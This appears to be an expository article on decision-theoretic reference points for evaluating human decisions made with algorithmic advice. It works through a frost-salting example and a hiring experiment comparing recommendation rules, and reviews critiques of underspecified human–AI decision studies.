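# Reference points for judging human decisions made with an algorithm's help: the feasible optimum, the best algorithm alone and the fair coin

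## What has to be specified before a decision can be judged

Algorithms now advise people on many decisions that people still make. A pretrial officer sees a risk score before setting bail, and a doctor sees a program's reading of a scan. To find out whether such help is worth having, researchers usually count how often the assisted person decides correctly. That count means little without a comparison. Three comparisons are especially useful: the best result anyone could have reached with the algorithm's help, the result of the best algorithm alone, and the result of a fair coin.

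Suppose people with an algorithm's help decide 80% of cases correctly. If the information in front of them could support at most 82%, they did about as well as anyone could. If the algorithm would have scored 90% by itself, their involvement lowered accuracy by ten percentage points. If 80% of the cases have the same right answer, a person could reach that score by always giving that answer, without looking at the algorithm's output. To tell these situations apart, an evaluator has to specify what the person could know and do, and how serious each mistake is.

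### A decision problem, written out

*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of someone who must decide whether to salt a parking lot before a possible frost. The *state* is the unknown fact that the decision depends on, here whether the temperature falls to freezing. The *actions* are to salt or not to salt. The *payoff* is a number for each action in each state: −100 for leaving the lot unsalted when it freezes, −10 for salting when it does not freeze, and 0 otherwise.

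A *signal* is anything the person sees before deciding, such as a forecast, a feature of the case or an algorithm's recommendation. In this example the signal is a forecast. The expected low is always 5°C, but the standard deviation is 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees, each equally often, and a larger standard deviation means a greater chance of frost. The last thing to specify is the *joint distribution*, which is the probability of each combination of signal and state. The second and third columns below show it, and the other figures are calculated from it and the payoffs.

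| Standard deviation of forecast | Probability of this forecast and frost | Probability of this forecast and no frost | Chance of frost, given this forecast | Better action | Its expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.00155 | 0.24845 | 0.62% | Do not salt | −0.62 |
| 3°C | 0.01195 | 0.23805 | 4.78% | Do not salt | −4.78 |
| 4°C | 0.0264 | 0.2236 | 10.56% | Salt | −8.94 |
| 5°C | 0.0397 | 0.2103 | 15.87% | Salt | −8.41 |

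A *decision problem* consists of the state, actions, signals, joint distribution and payoff. When an algorithm advises a human, one must also specify which signals each of them sees, because they may have different information.

Someone who knows the joint distribution but has not seen tonight's forecast can add up the frost column and get 0.0796, a chance of about 8%. That is the *prior* belief. The forecast turns it into a *posterior* belief through Bayes' rule, which here is a single division:

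P(frost given forecast) = P(frost and forecast) / P(forecast)

For the widest forecast this gives 0.0397 / 0.25, or about 16%. The *expected payoff* of an action is its average payoff, with each state weighted by its probability. If the chance of frost is p, not salting has an expected payoff of −100p and salting has one of −10(1 − p). Salting is therefore better once p exceeds 1/11, about 9%. (Wu and colleagues put the threshold at 10%, which changes nothing for these four forecasts.)

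The *rational agent* is an imagined decision-maker who knows the joint distribution, updates by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. Without a forecast, this agent never salts and averages −7.96 a night. With the forecast, the agent salts on the two riskier kinds of night and averages −5.69, so the forecast is worth 2.27 a night in this problem. Nobody who sees only this forecast can average better than −5.69.

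The best achievable score depends on the signal. One of the displays that Wu and colleagues consider shows only the expected low, which is 5°C every night, so the rational agent learns nothing from it and still scores −7.96. An average of −8 is therefore close to the best a person can do with that display, but a person who averages −8 with the full forecast has gained nothing from it.

Judging by the share of correct decisions would reverse the ranking in this example. The rational agent with the full forecast takes the action that suits the weather on only 55% of nights, because it salts on half the nights and most of those stay above freezing. Someone who never salts is right on 92% of nights but has a worse average payoff. The share of correct decisions can safely replace the payoff when every mistake lowers the payoff by the same amount. This is true in many experiments, but one has to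 check that it holds.

### What to compare the payoff with

A *recommendation rule* determines what message, if any, an algorithm sends the human for each input. The *feasible optimum* is the expected payoff of a rational agent who has the human's information and receives the algorithm's messages under the best possible recommendation rule. Comparing people's performance with this optimum shows how much of the achievable payoff they missed.

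The *algorithm-alone benchmark* is the expected payoff of the best rule that decides from the algorithm's information without a human. If the assisted human does worse than this, the organisation could have gained by automating the decision.

The *random-choice benchmark* is the expected payoff of choosing between the actions with a fair coin. It is a rough check on whether anyone used any information. In the parking lot example, the coin averages −8.58, and a person who knows that frost is rare can beat it without a forecast by never salting.

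The *human-alone benchmark* is the observed payoff of people who decide without the algorithm. Unlike the other comparisons, it does not follow from the decision problem and has to be measured. *Complementarity* means that the human with the algorithm does better than both the human alone and the algorithm alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) treats the better of those two as the minimum for successful collaboration and the rational agent's payoff as the maximum, so a team can exceed the minimum and still fall far short of the maximum.

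### When a shortfall is the person's fault

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that an experimenter may blame a gap between participants and the rational agent on human bias only if participants received the information a rational agent would need to find the best action. Participants need to know the possible states, the available actions and the payoffs. They also need to know enough about the joint distribution of signals and states to form a posterior belief, unless the signal already gives the posterior. The standard for judging a decision is the best response to that information, whatever happens afterwards. For example, if salting is the best response to a 16% chance of frost, a person who salts has decided well even if the night stays mild.

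A participant can lose payoff by starting from the wrong prior, misreading the signal, updating incorrectly, or picking the wrong action despite holding the right belief. When participants have the whole problem, a researcher can at least try to separate these errors. If the parking-lot experiment didn't tell participants the payoffs, one might assume that wasted salt is as bad as an icy lot and never salt, while another might assume that ice is a catastrophe and salt every night. Both could be reasoning perfectly about the problem as they understand it, but an experimenter who scored them by the hidden payoffs would record two kinds of bias.

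Missing information is often hard to spot. Hullman and colleagues describe an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights that might be delayed. Participants see each flight's features, a model's prediction, and a figure described as "the model's confidence in its prediction". They know that the model is right 80% of the time overall and that each error costs them 50 cents, but not how often flights are delayed. Participants who also see explanations of the predictions follow wrong advice more often, and the imaginary researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance.

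Hullman and colleagues object that a rational agent could not have solved this task either. The confidence figure gives the chance that the model is right for flights with these features, but not the chance that it is right given both the features and its prediction. The two are the same if the model always makes the same prediction for the same features, but participants can't tell from the instructions that it does. Either a clearer confidence figure or a set of past flights with their outcomes would fix the study.

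To see how common the problem is, they took 46 studies from a survey of human–AI decision research by Vivian Lai and colleagues. Two team members divided the coding and discussed the difficult studies together. In 39 studies the task had a right answer that people could be scored against, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions. Only 10 of these (26%) gave participants enough information in at least one treatment condition, 7 in every condition and 3 in some. Another 25 did not, and 4 reported too little for the coders to tell.

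Hullman and colleagues write that "at best" over 70% of the studies gave participants no chance to do well by the researchers' own standard. That figure counts the four unclear studies as failures. Depending on those four, the share could be as low as 64%, which is still bad, or as high as 74%.

Payment was a second weakness. Only 7 of the 39 studies judged participants by the same scoring rule that determined their pay. Another 14 paid everyone a flat amount, which gives a rational agent no reason to prefer one answer to another.

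The exact count is somewhat uncertain. In a January 2024 blog post introducing an earlier draft, Jessica Hullman reported 6 of 35 studies from a sample of the same size, so the totals changed as the authors decided which studies to include and how to classify them. The sample is also fairly old, since Lai and colleagues surveyed work from 2018 to 2021, before chatbots became everyday advisers. The low share still doesn't look like a mere result of how the studies were classified, but a count of more recent research could differ.

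Hullman argues in the post that a loosely specified task is not necessarily more realistic, even though people outside the laboratory rely on experience and are not given payoff tables. Participants bring different goals and beliefs to an experiment from those they have in life, so a mixture of their private guesses about the task need not resemble real behaviour. Assuming that participants already know, say, which flights tend to run late does not help, because the researcher would then be grading them on whether their background beliefs happen to match the data. Where such knowledge matters, Hullman and colleagues recommend recording people's own predictions before they see the algorithm's, as Guo and colleagues do, and treating those predictions as part of the available information.

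The criterion limits what researchers can conclude from an experiment but does not invalidate the experiment. If researchers randomly give some participants an algorithm and those participants decide better, the algorithm helped, however vague the instructions were. Researchers can also calculate how far people fell short of a rational agent who knows the joint distribution, but they cannot attribute the whole shortfall to faulty reasoning if nobody gave participants that knowledge. Meeting the criterion does not prove bias in the ordinary sense either, since a table of past cases may be enough for an ideal calculator but useless to a person with twelve minutes. Hullman and colleagues use the rational agent as a fixed standard for measuring departures and do not expect people to behave like it.

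Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, extend the argument to learning. People who find out the right answer after each case can work out some of what the experimenter did not tell them. Berger and colleagues recoded 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis and found that the typical study had a single session, no practice and no feedback on outcomes. The median number of trials was 30, and only 10 studies had any condition with such feedback.

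In conditions where the AI's output came with explanations, human–AI combinations did about 0.3 standard deviations better than the better partner alone when participants got feedback, and about 0.3 worse when they did not. The positive estimate is based on 24 effect sizes, and its credible interval includes zero. No study randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. Berger and colleagues call for experiments to settle this.

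People learn a joint distribution slowly from feedback. Thirty nights at the parking lot would bring two or three frosts, far too few for anyone to learn that one forecast means a 5% chance of frost and another an 11% chance.

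## A hiring experiment with every reference point calculated

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, describe an experiment small enough for a reader to work out all of these reference points by counting, which is rare among experiments on human decisions. The two Stanford researchers asked people online to play an employer with 25 imaginary job applicants. Each applicant is either good or bad, and the player should hire the good ones and turn down the rest.

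Whether an applicant is good depends on the role the applicant wants (Engineering, Sales or Communications) and on a personality type, labelled A to E. The player sees only the role and the algorithm has only the type, so each has useful information that the other lacks. In the preregistration, *An Online Experiment on Compliance to Recommendation Algorithms in a Hiring Task*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2023) said they wanted to learn whether people can ignore the algorithm when their own information settles whether the applicant is good, and follow it in other cases.

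The experimenters recruited players through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of the 1,675 people who began, about 35% could not continue because they got at least one of three questions about the applicants wrong, and 1,083 finished. The experimenters randomly assigned each player to one of four recommendation rules or to a control arm with no algorithm. The control arm had about 120 players and each of the other arms had about 240. Players with an algorithm then answered three more questions about how their rule worked, but a wrong answer did not exclude them.

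For each applicant the screen showed the role, the algorithm's message if there was one, a picture of the whole applicant pool, and a list of which types led to which message. Players saw all 25 applicants in random order and never learned whether they had decided correctly. They earned $2.04 for about 12 minutes, plus a $2 bonus if one randomly chosen decision was correct. Each correct hire or rejection therefore added 8 cents to a player's expected pay, so the share of correct decisions can stand in for the payoff here.

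This design meets the standard that Hullman and colleagues found most studies fail, because players had everything a rational agent would need. The experimenters also scored players by the same rule that set their bonuses.

### The applicant pool

| Type | Two Engineering applicants | Two Sales applicants | One Communications applicant | Good applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | Bad | Bad | 2 of 5 |
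| B | Good | Good | Bad | 4 of 5 |
| C | Good | Good | Bad | 4 of 5 |
| D | Good | Good | Good | 5 of 5 |
| E | Good | Bad | Good | 3 of 5 |
| All | 10 of 10 good | 6 of 10 good | 2 of 5 good | 18 of 25 |

The players saw this pool as a picture. The table reconstructs it from figures McLaughlin and Spiess report, on the assumption that every type has the same mix of roles. All Engineers are good, as are 60% of Sales applicants and 40% of Communications applicants. A rational agent who sees only the role is always right about Engineers and right 60% of the time about everyone else. Since that agent is right 76% of the time overall, 40% of applicants must be Engineers.

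That leaves three other applicants of each type. The control arm's results, which the paper breaks down by type, imply that 72% of all applicants, or 18 people, are good. Ten of them are Engineers. Two Sales applicants and one Communications applicant per type would account for the other eight (six in Sales and two in Communications), while one Sales and two Communications applicants would account for only seven. The number of good applicants in each type also follows from these results, and their roles follow from the descriptions of the four rules.

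### Scores without advice

McLaughlin and Spiess give the 76% for both role alone and type alone. They also say that a rational agent with the best of their rules would make a single mistake and so get 96% right. A table in the May 2024 version labels three levels "Feasible optimum" (96.0), "Algorithm by itself" (76.0) and "Random choice" (50.0). A figure in a later version has a line for the best algorithm alone and a dot for the rational agent in each arm, but its caption does not include the coin. The other levels below come from counting applicants in the table.

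A fair coin gets half of the decisions right. Hiring everyone gets 18 of 25 right, or 72%, and requires knowing only that most applicants are good.

A rational agent who sees the role hires Engineers and Sales applicants and rejects Communications applicants. These decisions are right for 10, 6 and 3 applicants respectively, a total of 19, or 76%. The best algorithm alone hires types B to E and rejects type A. It is right about 4, 4, 5 and 3 of the applicants it hires and 3 of those it rejects, also a total of 19. The experimenters chose the pool so that the two kinds of information would be equally valuable.

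Someone who saw both the role and the type would never make a mistake. The full-information optimum, which is the score of a rational agent who sees everything that either party sees, is therefore 100%. Neither party scores above 76% alone, so a good recommendation rule could help a lot.

### What each rule makes possible

All four rules use the personality type to choose one of three messages: "hire", "don't hire" or nothing. A *rule ceiling* is the score of a rational agent who sees the role and the messages from one rule.

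| Rule | Type A | Types B and C | Type D | Type E | Rule ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Don't hire | Hire | Hire | Hire | 84% |
| Complementary | Don't hire | Hire | Hire | Don't hire | 92% |
| Triage | Don't hire | No message | Hire | Hire | 92% |
| Complementary Triage | Don't hire | No message | Hire | Don't hire | 96% |

*Predictive* gives the decisions of the best algorithm alone as advice. It recommends "hire" whenever at least half of the applicants of that type are good. When the advice is "don't hire", the applicant must be type A, so the rational agent hires the two Engineers, rejects the other three and gets all five right. When the advice is "hire", the applicant is one of the 20 of type B, C, D or E. The agent hires all eight Engineers, who are all good, and all eight Sales applicants, six of whom are good. Two of the four Communications applicants are good,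 so the agent gets two right whether it hires or rejects them. The total is 5 + 8 + 6 + 2 = 21 correct decisions, or 84%.

*Complementary* leaves out the Engineers, because the player already knows they are good. It recommends "hire" for a type if at least half of that type's Sales and Communications applicants are good. This changes only the message for type E. Three of the five type-E applicants are good, but two of those are Engineers. Two of the remaining three applicants are bad, so the message is no longer "hire".

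A rational agent with this rule hires the Engineers regardless of the message. When the message is "don't hire", the agent correctly rejects all four Sales applicants and gets one of the two Communications applicants right. When the message is "hire", the agent hires the six Sales applicants, who are all good, and rejects the three Communications applicants because only one of them is good. It makes 23 correct decisions out of 25.

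*Triage* sends no message about types B and C, because the role alone always gives the right answer for these applicants. The agent's only mistakes come from the four Sales applicants in types D and E, two of whom are bad. *Complementary Triage* also sends no message about types B and C, but it uses the changed message for type E. The agent then can't distinguish the Communications applicants in A and E, which leads to one mistake.

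No other use of the three messages could do better. Leaving the Engineers aside, the types follow four patterns. In A neither Sales nor Communications applicants are good, in B and C only Sales applicants are, in D both are, and in E only Communications applicants are. With three messages, at least two patterns must share one, so the agent gets at least one applicant wrong. The feasible optimum is therefore 24 of 25, or 96%.

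If the algorithm always had to output either "hire" or "don't hire", with no option to output nothing, the feasible optimum would be 92%, four points lower. Each type has two Sales applicants, so a message given to types with good Sales applicants as well as types with bad ones leads to at least two mistakes. The only way to avoid such a message is to give A and E one message and B, C and D the other. Complementary does this, and it leads to one Communications mistake under each message.

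The 96% depends on a limit that the experimenters chose. With the same applicants, player and algorithm, the feasible optimum would rise to 100% if the algorithm had a fourth message, which would let it distinguish all four patterns, or if the player could see the letter.

### How people did without an algorithm

Players in the control arm decided 69.5% of cases correctly, almost 20 percentage points better than a fair coin. They would have done better by hiring everyone, and better still by following the role.

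Estimates from the rounded results published by type suggest that participants hired about 95% of Engineers, 60% of Sales applicants and a quarter of Communications applicants. So they used the role and understood which roles were better choices. Their mistake was to hire some Sales applicants and reject others, although nothing on the screen distinguished them.

This resembles *probability matching*, the habit of choosing an option as often as it turns out to be right instead of always choosing the likelier one. Hiring every Sales applicant is right 60% of the time, because 60% of them are good. Hiring 60% of them at random may feel natural, but it is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A player who matched in all three roles would score 71.2%, close to the observed result. However, players hired fewer Communications applicants than matching predicts, which brought them closer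 to the best policy of hiring none.

A researcher who compared these players only with the coin would have thought them rather good. They used their information, but so inconsistently that they did worse than a policy that needs none.

### The best algorithm alone was not the best adviser

With an algorithm's help, players decided correctly in 76.2% of cases under Predictive, 78.8% under Triage, 80.1% under Complementary Triage and 81.6% under Complementary.

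If every decision were an independent draw, the standard error would be about 0.8 points in the control arm and 0.5 in each of the others. The true errors are probably larger, because some players are consistently better than others. McLaughlin and Spiess allow for this by resampling players, rather than individual decisions, when they calculate confidence intervals. The gap of 5.4 points between Complementary and Predictive is much too large to be noise, but noise could explain the gap of 1.5 points between Complementary and Complementary Triage.

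Every rule improved on the unaided score. The Predictive rule, however, only brought people up to the level the algorithm would have reached alone. An employer who tested only this rule would conclude that the human adds nothing and could be removed.

That conclusion about the human would be wrong. People using Complementary achieved complementarity, scoring 5.6 points more than the best algorithm alone and 12.1 more than people without help. Complementary works poorly by itself, though. An employer who just carried out its messages would reject the four Engineers in types A and E and get only 72% right, no better than hiring everyone. It works as an adviser because a person who knows about the Engineers can correct those mistakes. Stanford University (2025) quotes Spiess as saying more generally that the best algorithm takes account of how a human will interact with its information.

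This depended on the players understanding their rule. Of the 961 people with an algorithm, 585 answered all three questions about it correctly and 376 got at least one wrong. Both groups did equally well with Predictive, but only the players who answered all three correctly did even better with the other rules. The players who got a question wrong did not achieve complementarity. This comparison needs a little caution, since people who answer such questions correctly may also be better at the task for other reasons. Still, the result is to be expected, because Predictive is the only one of the four rules that a player can follow blindly and still match the best algorithm alone.

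### The highest ceiling did not give the highest score

A rational agent would do best with Complementary Triage. The players did slightly better with Complementary, even though its ceiling is four points lower. They also did 2.8 points better with Complementary than with Triage, which has the same ceiling.

Calculating how each rule would perform if people responded in some simple way helps explain this. McLaughlin and Spiess distinguish people who follow every message from people who decide about Engineers themselves and follow the messages for other applicants. They also distinguish people who guess when there is no message from people who then rely on the applicant's role. The table below assumes that people who decide about Engineers themselves always hire them. Its first four rows come from counting applicants under these assumptions.

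| How people respond | Predictive | Complementary | Triage | Complementary Triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every message, guess when there is none | 76% | 72% | 64% | 60% |
| Follow every message, rely on the role when there is none | 76% | 72% | 84% | 80% |
| Hire all Engineers, follow messages about others, guess when there is none | 84% | 88% | 80% | 84% |
| Hire all Engineers, follow messages about others, rely on the role when there is none | 84% | 88% | 92% | 96% |
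| Actual players | 76.2% | 81.6% | 78.8% | 80.1% |

Each of the four rules is best for some way of responding. Complementary is best only if people use what they know about Engineers but guess when the algorithm sends no message. The control arm suggests that real players behaved roughly this way, since they hired nearly all Engineers but, without a message, treated Sales applicants almost at random. If players with an algorithm hired every Engineer they got a message about, followed the other messages, and decided like the control group when there was no message, Complementary would score 88%, Complementary Triage about 87% and Triage about 83%. Withholding messages loses its advantage because it leaves ten applicants to people who don't use the role consistently.

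Real players did worse than this in all four arms, so they must have made other mistakes. But the calculation explains how changing the rule can help a rational agent without helping an ordinary person. Here, a designer who chose the rule under which a rational agent does best would have lost a little accuracy or, at best, gained none.

### Could the designer have known?

An employer would rarely have the information that the players had. In a later version of the paper, McLaughlin and Spiess ask which rule a designer would choose based only on people's unaided decisions. The designer knows how often people hire and how often they are wrong for each type, but has to assume something about when people will follow advice.

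They express the assumption as a number, κ. People follow a recommendation at least κ times as often when their own decision would have been wrong as when it would have been right. If κ is 1, following advice may be unrelated to needing it. A larger κ means people are good at recognising when they need help. For each value of κ, the designer picks the rule that does best in the worst case the assumption allows.

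When κ is close to zero, the only safe recommendation is to hire type D, because all type-D applicants are good, so changing a rejection to a hire can't be a mistake. As κ increases, the method selects Predictive and then Complementary. With the published control figures, it switches to Complementary when κ is about 4. To choose that rule, the designer would have had to believe that people are about four times as likely to take advice when they need it as when they don't. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that they could not have learned from the unaided decisions which of the two rules would work better.

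They also propose using the experiment itself to choose the messages. For each personality type, the designer adopts the message from the arm in which people decided most accurately. This produces "don't hire" for A, no message for B and C, and "hire" for D and E, which is exactly Triage. The method is valid only if people respond to a message the same way whichever rule it comes from.

The results give good reason to doubt that they do. On the measured accuracies, choosing the best arm for each type cannot do worse than choosing one arm for all of them. So if the assumption held, players with Triage should have scored at least 81.6%, apart from sampling error, but they scored 78.8%.

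A rational agent would not satisfy the assumption either. Suppose the applicant wants a Communications job and the message is "hire". Under Triage, the applicant must be type D or E, both good, so the agent hires. Under Complementary, the applicant could be B, C or D, and only D is good, so the agent rejects the applicant. The same message leads to opposite decisions because it covers different groups of people under the two rules. One therefore has to evaluate a recommendation rule as a whole, and cannot build one by combining the messages that worked best in other rules.

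### How far the results reach

The reference points are exact because the experiment is artificial. The pool was small, everyone knew the joint distribution, and there were only two facts to combine. In real hiring, nobody has a chart of which combinations of role and personality make a good employee, and even full information would leave some uncertainty. An employer would have to estimate the joint distribution, and the 96% does not include the errors in that estimate.

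The players also had little reason to work hard. Going from the best score with the role alone to the feasible optimum would have raised a player's expected bonus by 40 cents. The rational agent thinks without effort, but a player who wanted to use Complementary perfectly had to look up three types in a picture and then go against the algorithm on Communications applicants. Players got no feedback, so they couldn't discover that hiring only some of the Sales applicants was costing them money.

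The ranking of the rules also depends on this particular pool. Ten of the 25 applicants are Engineers, and the player is certain about them while the algorithm has no information about them. Without the Engineers, Predictive and Complementary would send identical messages, and the 5.4-point difference between them would disappear.

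## The feasible optimum: what a rational agent could achieve with the algorithm

The hiring game is small enough that a reader can find its ceilings by counting applicants. Most decisions involve far more cases and some uncertainty that no information can remove, so their ceilings need a general definition.

### The definitions

Let θ be the unknown state and S(a, θ) the payoff of action a in that state. The human sees U, the algorithm takes X as input, and a recommendation rule f turns X into a message, f(X). In the hiring game, U was the role and X was the personality type. U and X may overlap, as they do when a manager reads a CV that the program also uses.

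Suppose the human has seen u and received the message m. For a rational agent in that position, the expected payoff is

V(u, m) = max over a of E[S(a, θ) given U = u and f(X) = m]

The *rule ceiling* is the average of V over all the combinations of information and message that can occur, weighted by how often they occur:

rule ceiling of f = E[V(U, f(X))]

The agent chooses after seeing u and m but before learning θ. In the parking lot example, an agent who could wait to see the weather would average 0 instead of −5.69.

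The *feasible optimum* is the highest rule ceiling in the set F of rules that the designer could use:

feasible optimum = max over f in F of E[V(U, f(X))]

The *full-information optimum* drops the messages and lets the agent see everything:

full-information optimum = E[max over a of E[S(a, θ) given U and X]]

McLaughlin and Spiess use nearly the same notation for a different goal. Their "optimal recommendation algorithm" is the rule that would give actual people the best results. That rule need not have the highest feasible optimum, though its feasible optimum still limits what people can achieve with it.

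### What "feasible" restricts

The definition holds fixed what each party can find out, what messages the algorithm can send, and who decides. If managers start to interview applicants, U changes and the optimum probably rises. The optimum describes the best use of the available information, so it can't show whether someone should have collected more.

The set F depends on the evaluator's purpose. Someone judging doctors who use software the hospital has already bought should put only that software's rule in F, and the feasible optimum is then that rule's ceiling. Someone deciding what software to build should include every rule the hospital could realistically install. The two evaluators can report different optima for the same doctors and both be right, provided they state which rules they allowed.

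Adding random noise to the messages never raises the optimum. If a rule tosses a coin to choose between two ways of turning X into a message, an agent who sees the coin does at least as well as one who doesn't. The agent who sees it scores the average of the optimal scores for the two ways, which cannot exceed the higher of them.

The human makes the final decision in every case. Some organisations instead let the algorithm decide some cases alone and pass the rest to a human. This cannot raise the optimum if the algorithm can either recommend an action or send no message, because a rational agent could get the same result by following every recommendation and using U when there is no message. Letting the algorithm decide some cases can still raise the actual score, because real people may not follow its recommendations.

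People may be unlikely to reach the feasible optimum. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) mentions a large pilot study that randomly gave some employment caseworkers a tool suggesting the best programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it. The rule ceiling would have been the same if they had followed every suggestion, because it depends on the information in the messages and not on whether anyone uses it.

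### Putting the reference points in order

No way of behaving that uses only U and the message can beat the rule ceiling on average. The human cannot distinguish between cases with the same u and the same m, and by definition no action in those cases has an expected payoff higher than V(u, m). Choosing at random or inconsistently gives a weighted average of such payoffs, which cannot exceed the largest of them. Since this is true for every u and m, it is also true of the average over all of them.

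The limit applies to averages, so individuals can exceed it by luck. With the Complementary Triage rule in the hiring game, two Communications applicants look identical to the player, but only one is good. A player who makes the best decision everywhere else, but hires one of these two at random and rejects the other, gets all 25 right half the time and 23 right the other half. That player's average is 24, which equals the limit.

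If a large group scores above the ceiling by more than chance can explain, the evaluator has made a mistake. Perhaps the people knew something that the evaluator left out of U, or the estimated joint distribution is wrong. Wu and colleagues apply this reasoning to published results, where an estimate that implies a score above the ceiling must be too high, for instance because of sampling error.

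More information never lowers a rational agent's score. An agent who receives a message can always ignore it, so every rule ceiling is at least as high as the score of a rational agent who sees U alone. An agent who sees U and the whole of X can work out the message any rule would produce and act on that message alone, so the full-information optimum is at least as high as every rule ceiling. It equals the highest ceiling when some allowed rule's message contains everything in X that would change the decision.

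The feasible optimum is also at least as high as the algorithm-alone benchmark, provided that the best algorithm may send its own decision as the message. A rational agent can then copy that decision every time and score exactly what the algorithm would score alone. The agent will depart from it only where U makes another action better, so this rule's ceiling is at least as high as the benchmark, and the feasible optimum is the highest ceiling of any rule.

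A different rule may have a ceiling below that benchmark. In the parking lot example, suppose a program has the full forecast and the caretaker has none of it. The program would average −5.69 if it decided alone. Suppose instead that it only sends the caretaker an alert on nights with the widest forecast, when the chance of frost is 16%. On the other nights the chance averages 5.3%, so a rational caretaker salts only after an alert. Wasted salt then costs an average of 2.10 a night and unsalted frost costs 3.99, so the ceiling is −6.09.

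A caretaker who averages −6.09 has made no mistakes but still does worse than the algorithm would alone. Replacing the caretaker with the algorithm would raise the score, but so would lowering the threshold for an alert. An evaluator who compared the caretaker only with the algorithm would blame the caretaker for a fault in the alerts.

### Where the idea came from

The calculation comes from research on charts. Wu and colleagues noticed that visualisation researchers usually ranked charts by how well people did with them, without asking how well anyone could have done. They proposed pairing each experiment with a calculation of how well a rational agent would do on the same task.

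The agent's score with one chart corresponds to a rule ceiling. The highest score across the charts being compared, which Wu and colleagues call the rational benchmark, corresponds to the feasible optimum. They also calculate the agent's score without any chart, the rational baseline. Psychologists who study perception already used a similar upper bound in ideal observer analysis. Wu and colleagues added the baseline as a lower reference point so that researchers could place people's scores on a scale.

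They tried this on an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which people used predicted arrival times to decide when to leave for a bus. In one of its three scenarios, a rational agent who knows the full forecast for each bus averages 1,171.8 points. With one of the text displays, the same agent averages 1,165.0, because different forecasts could produce the same sentence, so people using that display could not have recovered the 6.8-point difference by deciding more carefully.

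An agent who never looks at any display averages 1,078.7, so the text display lost about 7% of what the forecasts were worth. That agent also gets 92% of the optimum, so people can score close to the optimum here without learning much from the display.

In this framework, a chart and a recommendation rule have the same function, which is to turn detailed information into something a person sees. McLaughlin and Spiess cite Wu and colleagues for the reference points in their experiment. In their hiring game, the best rule they tested is also the best possible rule, whereas the maximum in Wu and colleagues' benchmark covers only the displays the experimenter chose to compare.

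### When the agent may only pick a side

Guo and colleagues carried the idea over to AI advice but gave their rational agent less freedom. The agent sees the features of the case, the person's own prediction and the AI's prediction, and then has to submit one of the two predictions. Write H for the person's prediction and A for the AI's:

rational benchmark = E[max of E[S(H, θ) given the signals] and E[S(A, θ) given the signals]]

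rational baseline = max of E[S(H, θ)] and E[S(A, θ)]

The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always submitting the person's prediction or always submitting the AI's. It is usually much harder to beat than Wu and colleagues' baseline, because it uses everything that went into the better set of predictions.

The restriction suits Guo and colleagues' purpose, which is to measure reliance. They define reliance as how often a person sides with the AI when their predictions differ, so the measure doesn't cover answers that match neither prediction. But they also claim that the benchmark is an upper bound on the expected performance of anyone in the experiment, which is true only under conditions that many tasks don't meet.

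Suppose 100 patients each have one of three conditions. The doctor's examination identifies condition 1 but can't separate conditions 2 and 3. The algorithm uses a scan that identifies condition 2 but can't separate conditions 1 and 3. When two conditions remain possible, the doctor and the algorithm each pick the more common one.

| Patients | True condition | Doctor's answer | Algorithm's answer |
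|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The doctor and the algorithm each diagnose 80 of the 100 patients correctly, and they disagree only when the patient has condition 3. A rational agent who is free to give any answer would name condition 3 whenever they disagree, and would get all 100 right. An agent who has to pick one of their answers would get only 80 right, so Guo and colleagues' benchmark equals their baseline and combining the two appears to add nothing. A doctor who noticed the pattern for half of the patients on whom they disagree would score 90%, well above the benchmark's supposed maximum of 80%.

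*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that, in tasks with more than two possible answers, a team may settle on one that neither the human nor the AI proposed.

The problem can also arise with only two actions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones, and their errors are independent. One flag raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, but two raise it to 83%. If treatment is worthwhile only when the chance of disease is above 50%, neither the doctor nor the AI alone would ever treat anyone, so an agent who has to choose between their decisions wouldn't either. An agent who can combine the flags would treat every patient who has both.

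The restricted benchmark also leaves out some of what the person knows. The agent learns what a doctor has noticed beyond the recorded features only through the doctor's prediction, which is the same whether the doctor is 51% or 99% sure.

Guo and colleagues' benchmark is therefore a true maximum when people always submit one of the two predictions and know nothing relevant that the agent doesn't. If people can give other answers, an evaluator who uses the benchmark may conclude that a team is near its limit even though much of the possible gain lies beyond it.

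Their argument that an explanation of the AI's prediction cannot help the rational agent depends on a similar condition, that the agent sees every feature the AI used. The explanation is then only a less detailed version of the features and the prediction, which the agent already has. In the hiring game the player did not see every feature, and an explanation that mentioned the applicant's personality type would have raised the feasible optimum to 100%.

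### Nobody calculates like this

Critics could object that the feasible optimum measures people against a standard they could never meet, because no doctor or manager knows the joint distribution and few would apply Bayes' rule correctly if they did. Amin and colleagues concede that people's beliefs fall far short of such knowledge in most real settings.

Wu and colleagues' work shows how far a rational agent can differ from a real person. They analyse an animated chart that shows one possible outcome after another, and note that a rational agent would watch it forever. In their bus experiment, one display showed only the average predicted arrival time. Every forecast in the experiment had a different average, so a rational agent could identify the whole forecast from that single number, which nobody waiting for a bus could do. The display therefore has the same ceiling as a full probability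 curve, even though it gives no information about uncertainty.

Some researchers prefer a benchmark with human limits. In *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) compared professional chess players with a program of about the same strength, because even the best programs cannot find the perfectly rational move in most positions. The comparison covered more than 100,000 moves from around 2,000 games. They used a much stronger program to rate both the players' moves and the weaker program's.

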